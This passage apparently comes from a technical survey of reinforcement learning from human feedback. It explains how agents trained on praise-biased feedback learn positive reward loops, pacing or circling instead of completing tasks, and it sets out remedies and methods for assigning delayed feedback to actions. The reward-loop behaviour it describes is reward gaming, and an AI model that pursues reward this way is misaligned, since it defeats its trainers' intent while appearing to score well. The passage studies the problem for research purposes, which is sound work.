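for some function $h$. Around a loop, each $h$ term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels. The proof in the other direction uses loops that start and end at zero progress to show that no other form works. Losing progress therefore has to cost exactly what gaining it earned. A reward equal to the agent's current progress fails this test, because an agent that stands still near the goal collects it at every step.

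### How often trainers create such loops

The problem depends on trainers giving more reward than punishment, and they usually do. Thomaz and Breazeal found that 16 of the 18 trainers in their cooking task gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone checked another 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the 45 gave more reward even though their Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

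A small recent study also found that feedback leaned towards praise on average. In Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, 14 people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Half the recordings showed clear failures, yet the average ratio of positive to negative presses was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one. The difference between the two faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

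A trainer can give mostly praise without creating a loop that an agent can repeat for net reward, since an agent that behaves well deserves praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) checked whether people's feedback creates such loops. They asked 39 people to teach cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house on a nine-tile grid without entering the garden. Each participant rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. For 38 of the 39, an agent that maximized their feedback with a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99 would have moved in a loop.

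When the researchers asked, 35 participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they weren't assuming that dogs can't add up rewards. Judging by participants' own answers about what dogs like, 36 of them had set up at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile. In 16 cases, the participant mostly rewarded dogs for being on the path, even when the dogs were walking away from the house, so a dog could have earned rewards by walking up and down. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner "that was right", not as something to collect, and expect the learner to understand this.

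The dogs in that experiment didn't learn, so nobody could see a loop develop. The earlier *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to real training. Its 37 participants taught one dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted the dog to improve, walk perfectly on days 6 and 7, and then spend day 8 on a six-step loop through the garden. On day 8, 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total. Their rewards for correct steps had shrunk over the training but never to zero. A single lap is a mild test, though, because someone who watched the dog circle for an hour would probably get stricter. The 2019 paper reports the same strong tendency to use feedback as communication when people trained agents that did learn, some of them by maximizing reward.

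Ho and colleagues add that a time limit doesn't remove the problem. If the corridor robot had 20 steps, it could pace back and forth five times and then walk to the goal, collecting 15 presses instead of 10.

### Testing different discount factors

To find out what such feedback does to a learning agent, Knox and Stone needed one that reliably finds the best plan for the feedback it has. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the agent planned badly. They built *VI-TAMER*, which combines TAMER's reward model with *value iteration*, a standard planning method that works out the value of each state from the values of the states next to it:

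$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Bigl[\hat{R}_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the agent needs to know these probabilities to plan. VI-TAMER repeats this update for every state about 40 times between one move and the next. When the trainer's feedback changes the reward model, the agent's plan reflects the change within a few moves.

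Knox and Stone's first experiment used old feedback and a different planner. The feedback came from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents for the 2009 paper on the *mountain car* task, in which a simulated car has to accelerate back and forth across two hills to get to the top of one of them. Knox and Stone kept the reward model learned from each person fixed and had new agents learn from it for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which here ended at the goal or after 400 steps.

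With a gamma of 1, the car never reached the goal in the last 500 episodes under any of the 19 models. With a gamma of 0.99, the same happened under 18 of them. Yet for every model, the agent with a gamma of 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the myopic one. The researchers watched five of the failing agents, and all five were driving in circuits. Agents with a gamma of 1 had often driven well early in training and then got much worse, which is consistent with learning the task first and discovering the loop later.

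The 19 people had given their feedback to myopic agents, and they might have trained a far-sighted one differently. In the second experiment, therefore, Mechanical Turk workers trained VI-TAMER live. They taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker's robot had a gamma of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each gamma value.

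Success fell as gamma rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the water five times at 0.9 and at 1 than at 0, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 could be chance. The researchers then searched each trainer's reward model for loops with a positive total and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83%. (The preview at the start of the article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the results section.)

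Trainers did try to adapt. Everyone with a myopic robot gave more reward than punishment, but most of those whose robots had a gamma of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One worker in the 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Adapting often wasn't enough, since half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a loop that earned net reward somewhere in the maze. The few who left none had all given less than two thirds as much reward as punishment. Within each setting, the robots that never reached the water received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that reached it.

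Each setting had few trainers, so the success rates are imprecise. But the experiment removes the main doubt about the mountain-car result, because these trainers could see how their own robot responded and adjust their feedback.

### Looking less far ahead

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor (gamma). In each cell of the corridor, a myopic robot compares +1 for going forward with 0 for going back, so it walks to the goal. Knox and Stone see their results as justifying the low discount factors in earlier projects. The drawback, which TAMER shares, is that the user must teach the right move everywhere. If someone blocks the usual route, the user has to start teaching again.

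Another option is to make all feedback negative, so that the agent finishes as soon as it can. This works only if finishing is always good. Suppose the corridor had a pit one step behind the start, and falling in also ended the run. With -1 for every step and gamma at 0.99, walking to the goal would give a return of -9.6 and jumping into the pit would give -1, so the agent would choose the pit. Knox and Stone reject all-negative feedback because it assumes that every way of ending the task is a success, when the trainer should decide that.

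Eggers and colleagues tried correcting the feedback instead. Their version of TAMER scores the user on how often they reward bad moves, and when the score gets too low it randomly turns some positive presses into negative ones. In a small simulated maze it did better than ordinary TAMER when half or two thirds of the feedback was positive, although with two thirds the agent still hadn't achieved a positive score after ten episodes. This method has two problems as a remedy for positive circuits. It compares the user's presses with a programmed reward for the task, and a designer who has such a reward could train the robot on it directly. Also, TAMER is myopic, so its failures in this test came from users rewarding the wrong moves, not from the agent adding up rewards around a loop.

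### Sending the robot back to the start

Knox and Stone's more ambitious remedy keeps gamma high and changes what happens at the goal. The tasks so far were *episodic*, meaning that the episode ended when the robot reached the goal, and so did the praise. In a *continuing* task, the robot goes back to the start when it reaches the goal, and it counts the feedback from the next walk as a consequence of finishing this one.

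In the corridor, a robot that always goes forward now earns +1 on every step, for a total discounted reward of 1/(1 - 0.99) = 100. Pacing still earns only 50.3, so the robot goes to the goal.

Giving +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back is the same as giving +0.5 for forward and -0.5 for back, then adding 0.5 to every step. In the episodic version, the added 0.5 raises the value of pacing, which goes on forever, by 50, but raises the value of a ten-step walk by only 4.8. In the continuing version, both go on forever, so it raises both values by 50 and the robot's choice depends only on the +0.5 and -0.5. A constant bias towards praise therefore can't change the best policy in a continuing task.

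Restarting helps only if the bias is constant. If the trainer rewards every step on the path, whichever way the learner is facing, pacing also earns +1 per step, so it is worth exactly as much as walking to the goal.

When Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task, with 107 trainers after exclusions, success no longer dropped at high gamma. It was generally high at every gamma below 1, and the group with a gamma of 0.99 had the largest share of robots that reached the water five times. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human feedback, at least with time steps this long.

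They also tested whether the far-sighted robots had learned more than a route, using only robots that had succeeded in training. At a gamma of 0.99, 18 of 19 could find the water from all ten cells off the shortest path. When that path was blocked two cells before the water, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none at the lower settings. So a high gamma can spare the user some of the step-by-step teaching that a myopic agent needs. Part of the advantage in the first test may have come from experience, though, since robots with different gammas may have visited the off-path cells more or less often during training.

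### When the agent can't plan for every state

VI-TAMER can update every state because the maze has only 30. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on states near its current position, as Q-learning and many planning methods do. Knox and Stone wrote a second version, *aVI-TAMER*, to test the effect of this. It simulates paths of up to 40 moves from the robot's position and updates only the values along them. Gamma was 0.99 throughout.

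In the continuing maze, the median robot with local updates needed 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Robots with local updates were also much less likely to reach it ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again the cause. All values start at 0, and because most feedback is positive, the states that the robot has updated tend to have higher values than those it hasn't. In the corridor, if the user praises the robot's first two steps, the cells behind it have positive values while the ones ahead are still at 0, so it turns back. It never gets near the goal, so the user can't reward the steps that would lead it there.

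Making the task continuing gave these robots no clear advantage in overall success, but it may have helped them keep what they learned. Among robots that had completed the route in the fewest possible moves early on, about 37% later relapsed in the continuing version and 78% in the episodic one, though these groups had only 11 and 9 robots.

Results were similarly mixed when the researchers ran the 19 old mountain-car models as a continuing task. Agents did better than in the episodic version at every gamma from 0.3 up, and at 0.99 they took an average of 153 fewer steps per episode. They still did badly at gammas above 0.9. The best average, at 0.7, was about 8 steps better than the myopic agent's, a difference that could be due to chance.

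The last experiment added a failure state to the maze, a pit closer to the start than the water. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best on every measure, and clearly better than VI-TAMER in the episodic version. Oddly, in the episodic version, the robots with local updates succeeded significantly more often than those with full planning. Knox and Stone explain that the weaker planner was less likely to find loops that collected positive reward. An agent that is worse at maximizing feedback may therefore serve the user better when the behavior that maximizes it isn't what the user wants.

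Based on these results, they recommend myopic learning for practical systems, which can rarely update every state. They see far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as the better direction for research, if someone can solve the problem with local updates.

### The same loop without a trainer pressing buttons

Researchers have since found positive circuits in systems that get their rewards in other ways. In one form of imitation learning, a classifier compares the agent's actions with an expert's and rewards the ones that match. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and 0 for anything else, just as the corridor user does. With gamma near 1, the agent can again collect more reward by alternating between an expert action and a wrong one than by completing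 the task. The paper calls this "survival bias".

In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for rewards that explain the choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that if each clip is a single step, adding the same constant to every reward explains the choices equally well, so the data can't distinguish a user who gives +1 and 0 from one who gives +0.5 and -0.5. In an episodic corridor with gamma at 0.99, the robot paces under the first set of rewards but goes to the goal under the second. The paper suggests that this may be part of why researchers so often force every episode to have the same length.

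Misinterpreting what people are judging can also cause the loop. An action's *advantage* is how much better or worse it is than what the agent would otherwise do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* argues that human feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward, because trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current level. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm learns advantages from people's preferences and then adds them up as if they were rewards. In tasks without chance events, the agent never finishes if the best available loop has a positive total, and finishes if that total is negative. The paper does not establish what determines the sign in a given task, so it warns designers not to rely on the sign.

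A constant bias does little harm in one method of training language models. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a reward model on yes-or-no judgments of responses, and having more labels of one kind shifts the model's scores up or down. The shift is roughly the same for every response unless the imbalance is too severe. The language model then learns through GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, so the shared shift mostly cancels out.

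## How late feedback is matched to the action it judges

In the examples of pacing and loops, the agent could always match each press to the move it judged. But a live trainer needs time to react, so the agent may be doing something else when the press arrives.

The corridor robot's user presses 0.7 seconds after each half-second move begins, which is 0.2 seconds into the next move. Crediting each press to the move in progress does little harm if the robot goes forward nearly every time, because the next move is usually the same as the last. If the robot alternates between forward and back, each move receives the feedback meant for the other. If it picks moves at random, the current move has no connection with the previous one, so praise and criticism average out to 0 for both moves and the robot learns nothing, however long the user keeps training. Late feedback therefore does the most damage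 while the agent is exploring.

Slowing the agent down would make it easier to match feedback to actions. Knox and Stone point out that a designer can do this in a simulation, though it may change the character of the task. It isn't possible with something like a helicopter in flight. In their experience, a trainer can judge each move separately when moves are several seconds apart, but several moves per second is too fast. They had not studied where the limit lies. In Tetris, where players place less than one piece per second, Knox and Stone applied each feedback press entirely to the last placement.

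### Dividing a press among recent moves

For faster tasks, TAMER starts from a probability density $f$ over the trainer's delay. This is a curve whose area between two times gives the chance that the delay falls between them. If move $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For the move still in progress, $t_{i-1}$ is 0. The shares add up to 1, and each is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that move. This assumes every press is about a single move. Knox and Stone expected this to be wrong at times, but thought it would do little harm because the method spreads credit across moves anyway.

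For their maze experiments, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.15 and 0.40 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay occurred. The window is 0.25 seconds long, so each 0.1 seconds of overlap with it earns 40% of the press. Suppose moves last 0.1 seconds and the press comes exactly as one ends:

| When the move took place | Overlap with the window | Share of the press |
|---|---|---|
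| 0.3 to 0.4 seconds before the press | 0.10 seconds | 40% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 seconds before | 0.05 seconds | 20% |
| 0 to 0.1 seconds before | None | 0% |

The maze robot moved much more slowly, once every 0.8 seconds. If a press comes 0.2 seconds into a move, the window overlaps that move by 0.05 seconds and the previous one by 0.20 seconds, so the current move gets 20% of the credit and the previous one gets 80%.

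The corridor robot's late presses also come 0.2 seconds into the next move, so their credit is split the same way. In the earlier log of a walk with one mistake, the late presses gave the mistake a + and the recovery from it a -. With divided credit, the mistake gets 80% of the -1 meant for it and 20% of the +1 meant for the move before, for a total of -0.6. The recovery gets +0.6. Both labels now have the right sign, though they are weaker than the user intended.

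### From shares to predictions

The reward model can use these shares in more than one way. In the 2009 version, Knox and Stone multiplied the model's prediction for each recent move by that move's share, added the results, and compared the sum with the value of the press. Suppose the model predicts 0 for a step back and +1 for a step forward, and 80% of the credit for a press of -1 goes to a step back and 20% to a step forward. The combined prediction is 0.2, so the error is -1.2. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction for the step back falls by 0.19 and the one for the step forward by 0.05.

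In this version, if the delay density is right, the average press equals the sum of the trainer's judgments of the recent moves, each weighted by its move's share. If the sequences of moves vary enough, the model can then estimate each judgment separately, much as someone could work out the price of each item from enough shopping bills with different combinations of items.

The maze robots used a simpler version, in which each move's label was the sum of its shares of every press. The model learned from that label once the move was too old to receive more credit. Two quick presses therefore counted for about twice as much as one, and Knox and Stone told their participants that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. The drawback is the blurring in the corridor example, where the labels were ±0.6 instead of ±1.

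The 2009 mountain-car experiment was a real test of TAMER's credit assignment because the car acted about every 0.15 seconds, while Knox and Stone assumed that feedback came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds late. On average, the agents that people trained did better over the first five episodes than a standard learner that the researchers had tuned for 20 episodes, and about equally well after that. Dividing the credit evidently worked well enough for the car to learn, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse TAMER would have done without it.

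### Deep TAMER

The early TAMER agents worked from a few numbers, such as a car's position and speed. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced their simple reward model with a neural network that could learn from images, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

They also changed how the agent used the delay density. Deep TAMER pairs each press $h$ with every recent state and action, and trains the network to reduce the error for each pair:

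$$w\,\bigl[\hat{R}_H(s,a) - h\bigr]^2$$

The *importance weight* $w$ is the area under the delay density for that action, calculated like TAMER's shares. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so one press applied to roughly 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

| Task | Length of a step | Assumed delay | Steps that share a press |
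|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2009 | 0.15 seconds | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds | 3 or 4 |
| Maze, 2014 | 0.8 seconds | 0.15 to 0.40 seconds | 1 or 2 |
| Atari Bowling, 2017 | About 0.05 seconds | 0.2 to 4 seconds | About 76 |

In this formula, the target for every paired action is the full value of the press. A small weight makes the network learn the pair more slowly but doesn't lower the target. If an action's only feedback is 20% of a +1 that the user meant for another action, the maze version labels it 0.2, while Deep TAMER will eventually predict +1 for it unless other feedback or similar situations change the prediction. Such errors average out when the user judges most actions, but when the user judges few, actions that happened to come just before or after a judged one can keep credit meant for it.

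A network needs more updates to learn than people can supply by pressing. Deep TAMER therefore stores every press, with the steps in its window, in a *feedback replay buffer*. The network learns from each press on arrival, then from random samples of old presses every 10 steps. Trainers pressed about once every 25 steps, so there were about 2.5 updates from the buffer for each one from new feedback. The buffer kept all of a session's presses, up to about 1,000, whereas the original TAMER favored recent data.

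Before training the agent with human feedback, the researchers also had it play at random and trained part of the network to compress the game's images into 100 numbers. This left far fewer connections to train with the feedback.

After 10 minutes of practice, nine people each trained a Bowling agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Several deep reinforcement learning methods of the time had scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after training for days on the game's own score.

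Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents failed to learn the game. Warnell and colleagues think this was because its simple reward model couldn't handle images. So the success is weak evidence that a 4-second window is a good choice. A long window may suit Bowling, because the player makes a few decisive moves and then watches the ball roll. A trainer who waits to see the pins fall before giving feedback can still reward the release or the spin. *DQN-TAMER*, which followed a year later, tested delay more directly with simulated trainers.

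### Eligibility traces

An *eligibility trace* gives each recent action a weight that fades with every step. Researchers designed traces to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, by letting a reward update the actions that led up to it as well as the last one. They also give a late press some chance of reaching the action it was about. The agent keeps a trace $e$ for each state and action and updates it at every step:

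$$e_t(s,a) = \begin{cases} \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s,a) + 1 & \text{if the agent just took action } a \text{ in state } s \\ \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s,a)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the error in the latest estimate, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus what the agent expected. The setting $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, controls how quickly traces fade. An action taken $n$ steps ago has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^n$ if the agent hasn't repeated it since.

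The trace is always largest for the newest action, which the trainer has had the least time to judge. Suppose each move lasts 0.1 seconds, the trainer gives feedback just as a move ends, and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.8. The newest move then gets 20% of the total weight. The three moves before it, which TAMER's maze window would credit, share 39%, and moves from more than 0.4 seconds ago get the remaining 41%. A designer can improve on this by starting the trace at the action taken one reaction time earlier, but must then know the trainer's reaction time.

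Traces also fade per step, not per second, so a setting that works for a slow agent can make traces fade far too soon in a fast one. Knox and Stone describe the same effect with the discount factor, gamma. A 2011 project by Pilarski and colleagues used a gamma of 0.99 with 5-millisecond steps, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. A myopic agent, with a gamma of 0, needs a fading rate that doesn't depend on gamma, because otherwise every trace would vanish after one step.

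*Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) raises a similar objection in research on how brains learn. Exponentially fading traces mix together everything that happens during the delay, so a late signal can't be matched to its cause. The paper replaces them with traces modelled on a cascade of chemical reactions, and reports that these can assign credit precisely over delays from seconds to minutes. It models changes in the connections between neurons and does not test the idea with human trainers.

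This could help because two fading memory traces in sequence can give the most weight to actions from a certain time ago. When an action sets off one trace, and that trace feeds a second that fades at the same rate, the second starts at 0, rises to a peak and then fades. Its curve is a gamma density with a shape parameter of 2. Knox and Stone used a density of this type, gamma(2.0, 0.28), to illustrate TAMER's credit assignment in 2009, so two traces in sequence can assign credit in much the same way as TAMER's integral.

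### When a judgment takes longer than expected

All these methods depend on the trainer's delay matching the designer's assumption, and they fail in different ways when it doesn't. In the maze, with moves of 0.8 seconds and the 0.15 to 0.40 second window, most of the credit goes to the right move if the user presses between about 0.3 and 1.1 seconds after it begins. If the user takes 1.3 seconds, the press comes 0.5 seconds into the next move, and the whole window falls inside that move, so it gets all the credit. If the user anticipates a move and presses 0.1 seconds after it begins, the previous move gets all the credit.

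Deep TAMER's 4-second window would be safer here but much less precise. With a 1.3-second delay, the intended move and the three before it would each get 21% of the credit, and two other moves would get 8% each. If the user rewards every good move and punishes a single mistake, the mistake and the three good moves before it each end up with an average label of about +0.58. The agent can't identify the mistake from one run. It needs more runs in which different moves surround the same mistake.

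Assigning each press entirely to the last action works perfectly when the user responds within one step, but every later press goes to the wrong action.

These delays are likely to vary with the judgment. To justify their minimum of 0.2 seconds, Knox and Stone cited William Hockley's 1984 study of people's response times in laboratory search tasks. When people searched for an item on a display, adding more items slowed the whole range of responses, including the fastest. When they searched their memory, adding items left the fastest responses about as quick but made the slow ones much slower. If judging a robot works similarly, the designer might have to shift the whole delay window for a harder task, or allow for a longer tail. The gamma density from 2009 gives about a 13% chance of a delay over one second, whereas the uniform window in the maze allows no delay over 0.4 seconds. The search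 tasks didn't involve training a learner, though, so their exact times may not apply.

Variation in delay within one session may be the hardest to handle. A user might punish a crash immediately but need two seconds to decide that a detour was unnecessary. With a short window, the agent would assign the punishment for the crash to the right move but consistently assign the punishment for the detour to the wrong one. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the errors are systematic. A supervisor who takes over from a robot too late creates a similar mismatch.

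### Late observations and distant causes

Researchers also use "delay" for two problems that TAMER's credit assigner doesn't solve. In one, the agent's own observations arrive late, for instance because of slow sensors or a slow network. Lee, Kim and Han (2026) study this problem in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, although they call it "delayed feedback" in the title. At each step, the agent sees the state it was in $\Delta$ steps ago and has to act without seeing its current state.

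The usual remedy is to combine the last observed state with the actions taken since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1})$$

If the corridor robot's observations come three steps late, it has to distinguish 88 situations instead of 11, because each of the 11 cells can be followed by 8 possible sequences of moves. Each further step of delay doubles the number. Lee and colleagues reduce it by merging histories that imply the same current state. From cell 4, for example, going forward, forward and back leads to cell 5, and so does going back, forward and forward. If each move always has the same effect from a given cell, merging leaves no more situations than there were without the delay, and the best policy is still available. Their upper bound on the experience Q-learning needs then no longer grows with the delay. When chance affects the moves, the merging is only approximate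 and the agent may lose some performance. In simulated control tasks, their method outperformed other ways of handling late observations, especially when delays were long.

When the trainer is slow, the robot sees its own cell immediately and only the trainer's judgment is late. The robot can remember its recent moves, but that isn't enough to identify which one the trainer was judging. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each reward arrives together with the observation it belongs to.

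The other problem is a reward that arrives immediately but depends on much earlier actions. The sensor at the end of the corridor gives the reward as soon as the robot reaches the goal, but all ten steps contributed. Methods for this problem have to work out which actions mattered across a whole episode, which can last thousands of steps. *SpikeCredit* (2026) does this with artificial neurons that build up charge and fire in spikes. The charge changes slowly, so it preserves a record of past behaviour, while the spikes mark notable events. The method learns to infer from this record which steps contributed to a late outcome.

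Knox and Stone expected an attentive trainer to remove most of this problem by judging each action with its long-term effects in mind. They made an exception for behaviour that is temporarily hidden or whose results take time to appear. For example, a user may not know whether a robot packed a box well until someone opens it. A delay density that covers a few seconds can't connect that judgment to the packing.

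### What lateness costs if the agent knows what each press is about

Theorists measure the cost of delay as *regret*, the total reward an agent misses compared with taking the best action every time. The simplest setting for this is a bandit, like the rat-chasing task, where actions don't affect what happens next. Let each action $a$ have a fixed average reward that is $\Delta_a$ below that of the best action, and let the feedback for each action arrive after the agent has taken $d$ more. Then an agent can keep its expected regret over $T$ steps within:

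$$R_{\text{late}}(T) \;\le\; R_{\text{prompt}}(T) + d \sum_a \Delta_a$$

The first term on the right is the regret of an ordinary learning algorithm with prompt feedback. The second is the extra regret caused by the delay, which doesn't grow with the length of training. Suppose a robot has four possible moves, one correct move that earns +1 and three wrong ones that earn -1, so each wrong move adds 2 to the regret. If feedback comes three steps late, the extra regret is at most 3 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 18, the equivalent of nine additional wrong moves.

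A store of past results, placed between the algorithm and the agent, shows why. When the algorithm selects an action, it receives a stored result for that action if there is one. Otherwise the agent takes the action repeatedly until a result for it arrives, and any further results go into the store. The agent therefore takes an action only when the store has no result for it, so the algorithm has already used every earlier result for that action except at most $d$ that have not yet arrived. This means the agent takes each action at most $d$ more times than the algorithm selects it.

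This result assumes that an action's average reward never changes. If rewards can change arbitrarily, as they might with a trainer whose standards shift, a simple remedy is to run $d+1$ copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. If one copy's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ with prompt feedback, the total is

$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{d+1}\,\sqrt{T}$$

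Here the delay multiplies the regret instead of adding a fixed amount. With feedback three steps late, this method's bound doubles.

Both arguments also depend on having a record of which action produced each result. A website that tests advertisements usually has one, since it can link a purchase to the advertisement the customer saw. A human trainer's button press comes with no such record. The random robot at the start of this section received its feedback only one step late, but it credited every press to the wrong move and never improved, so its regret kept growing. A delay of a few steps does little harm to an agent with a human trainer as long as the agent attributes the feedback correctly.

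### Estimating the delay

An agent could use its own random moves to estimate how late the trainer's feedback is. It would record forward as +1 and back as -1. For each possible delay, it would then multiply each press by the move that came that many steps earlier and average the results. If the trainer judges every move correctly and is always one step late, the average is 1 for a delay of one step and close to 0 for every other delay. If instead half the presses come one step late and half come two steps late, both of those averages are about 0.5. The averages therefore estimate how often each delay occurs, to within about 0.1 after 100 presses. Occasional mistaken presses shrink all the averages by the same proportion.

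Comparing averages across delays only works if the robot's moves vary, because a robot that always goes forward gets the same average for every delay. It also requires knowing that forward is the right move. Without that knowledge, the agent could train several reward models, each assuming a different delay, and keep the one that best predicts new presses. It would still need separate delay estimates for praise and criticism if the user praises quickly but criticizes slowly.

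*Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns delays from experience, but these are the delays before an action's effects appear in the agent's environment, not a trainer's delays in giving feedback. In one test, its estimates became less accurate as the delays became more random. The average mismatch across the five cases reported rose from 0.19 to 0.73, where 0 is a perfect match. If the same is true of people, a trainer whose delays vary unpredictably would be harder to model than one who is just slow.

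Some methods still match human feedback to actions with a fixed window. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026), a person watched recordings of imperfect attempts at a navigation task and pressed to mark behaviour as good or bad. Each press applied to the preceding 600 milliseconds, and several presses in quick succession added up to a stronger signal. The method uses that signal to make the judged action more or less likely in a policy the agent learns by imitation. For a simulated walking task, where a program generated the feedback, Poole and Lee also marked the last 15 steps before each fall as bad.

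Recordings offer a remedy that a live robot can't, since a designer could slow them down or let the viewer pause before each judgment.

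## Late corrections and end-of-task verdicts in robot training

People who train robot arms today usually watch the robot attempt a task, take over its controls when something goes wrong, hand control back, and mark the attempt as a success or a failure at the end, rather than pressing an approval button. The final mark is a sparse reward, and the takeover is delayed feedback that includes a demonstration.

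In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains a model this way to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They train a value function to predict how many steps remain until success, and use it to spread each verdict over the whole attempt. If the value function predicts 40 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts 45 instead of 30, those ten steps count as a setback of 15. The model learns from both good and bad movements, which are labelled as such. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

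Takeovers come from imitation learning, in which the robot copies what people do and needs no reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to DAgger, which has an expert label the right action in the states the learner reaches. HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version, lets the expert take the controls whenever the robot struggles. HIL-SERL, a 2025 system that many later studies use as their baseline, adds a success mark so the robot can also improve by reinforcement learning. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL for requiring a person to keep intervening throughout training.

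### What the two signals leave out

Suppose a robot is meant to follow a line down a corridor but drifts another 2 cm to the left with every step. An attentive supervisor takes over when the robot is 10 cm off the line, while a distracted one takes over at 60 cm, just before it hits the wall, and steers it back.

The late recording shows the robot how to get away from a wall. In it, the robot also passes through the point 10 cm from the line, but by then it is heading inwards. The robot still has no example of what to do at 10 cm while heading outwards, so it will drift and someone will have to rescue it again.

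The success mark has a different flaw, which is that it can credit the robot for a mistake a person corrected. Suppose an attempt takes 40 steps. The robot makes a mistake in steps 21 to 25, a person takes over in steps 26 to 32, and the robot then finishes the task. With a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor (gamma) of 0.98, the return from step 25 is $0.98^{15}$, or about 0.74. Without the rescue it would have been 0. If the right move at step 25 would have finished the task seven steps sooner, its return is about 0.85. A robot that has tried both moves will still favor the right one, but by a gap of only 0.11 instead of the 0.85 it would see without the rescue. A robot that has never tried the right move has little incentive to try it, because the mistake already earns a high return.

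HIL-SERL's update passes back the value of the robot's own next action, not the person's. When a person takes over, the robot doesn't carry out its own action, so the network has to estimate that action's value from similar data. The most similar data is often the person's successful correction.

### Learning from how late the takeover was

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tackle the first flaw. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), is imitation learning and makes no use of a success mark. They assume that the supervisor has a private cost $c^*(s,a)$ for each action and takes over when the total for the last $w$ steps and the current one exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

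$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

A distracted supervisor has a higher threshold for taking over. If each drifting step adds 0.1 to the running total, a supervisor with a threshold of 1 takes over on the 11th step, and one with a threshold of 2 on the 21st. A single serious error can trigger a takeover immediately. With a window of 30, a drift that adds 0.05 per step never totals more than 1.55, so the second supervisor would never take over.

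An older method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), allows for reaction time by marking a fixed stretch of states as bad. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), this stretch begins shortly before the person takes over and ends shortly before they hand back control. The later the takeover, the longer the stretch has to be, and the more harmless steps it wrongly marks as bad. The method did poorly when Zhu and colleagues marked all 30 steps before a takeover as bad.

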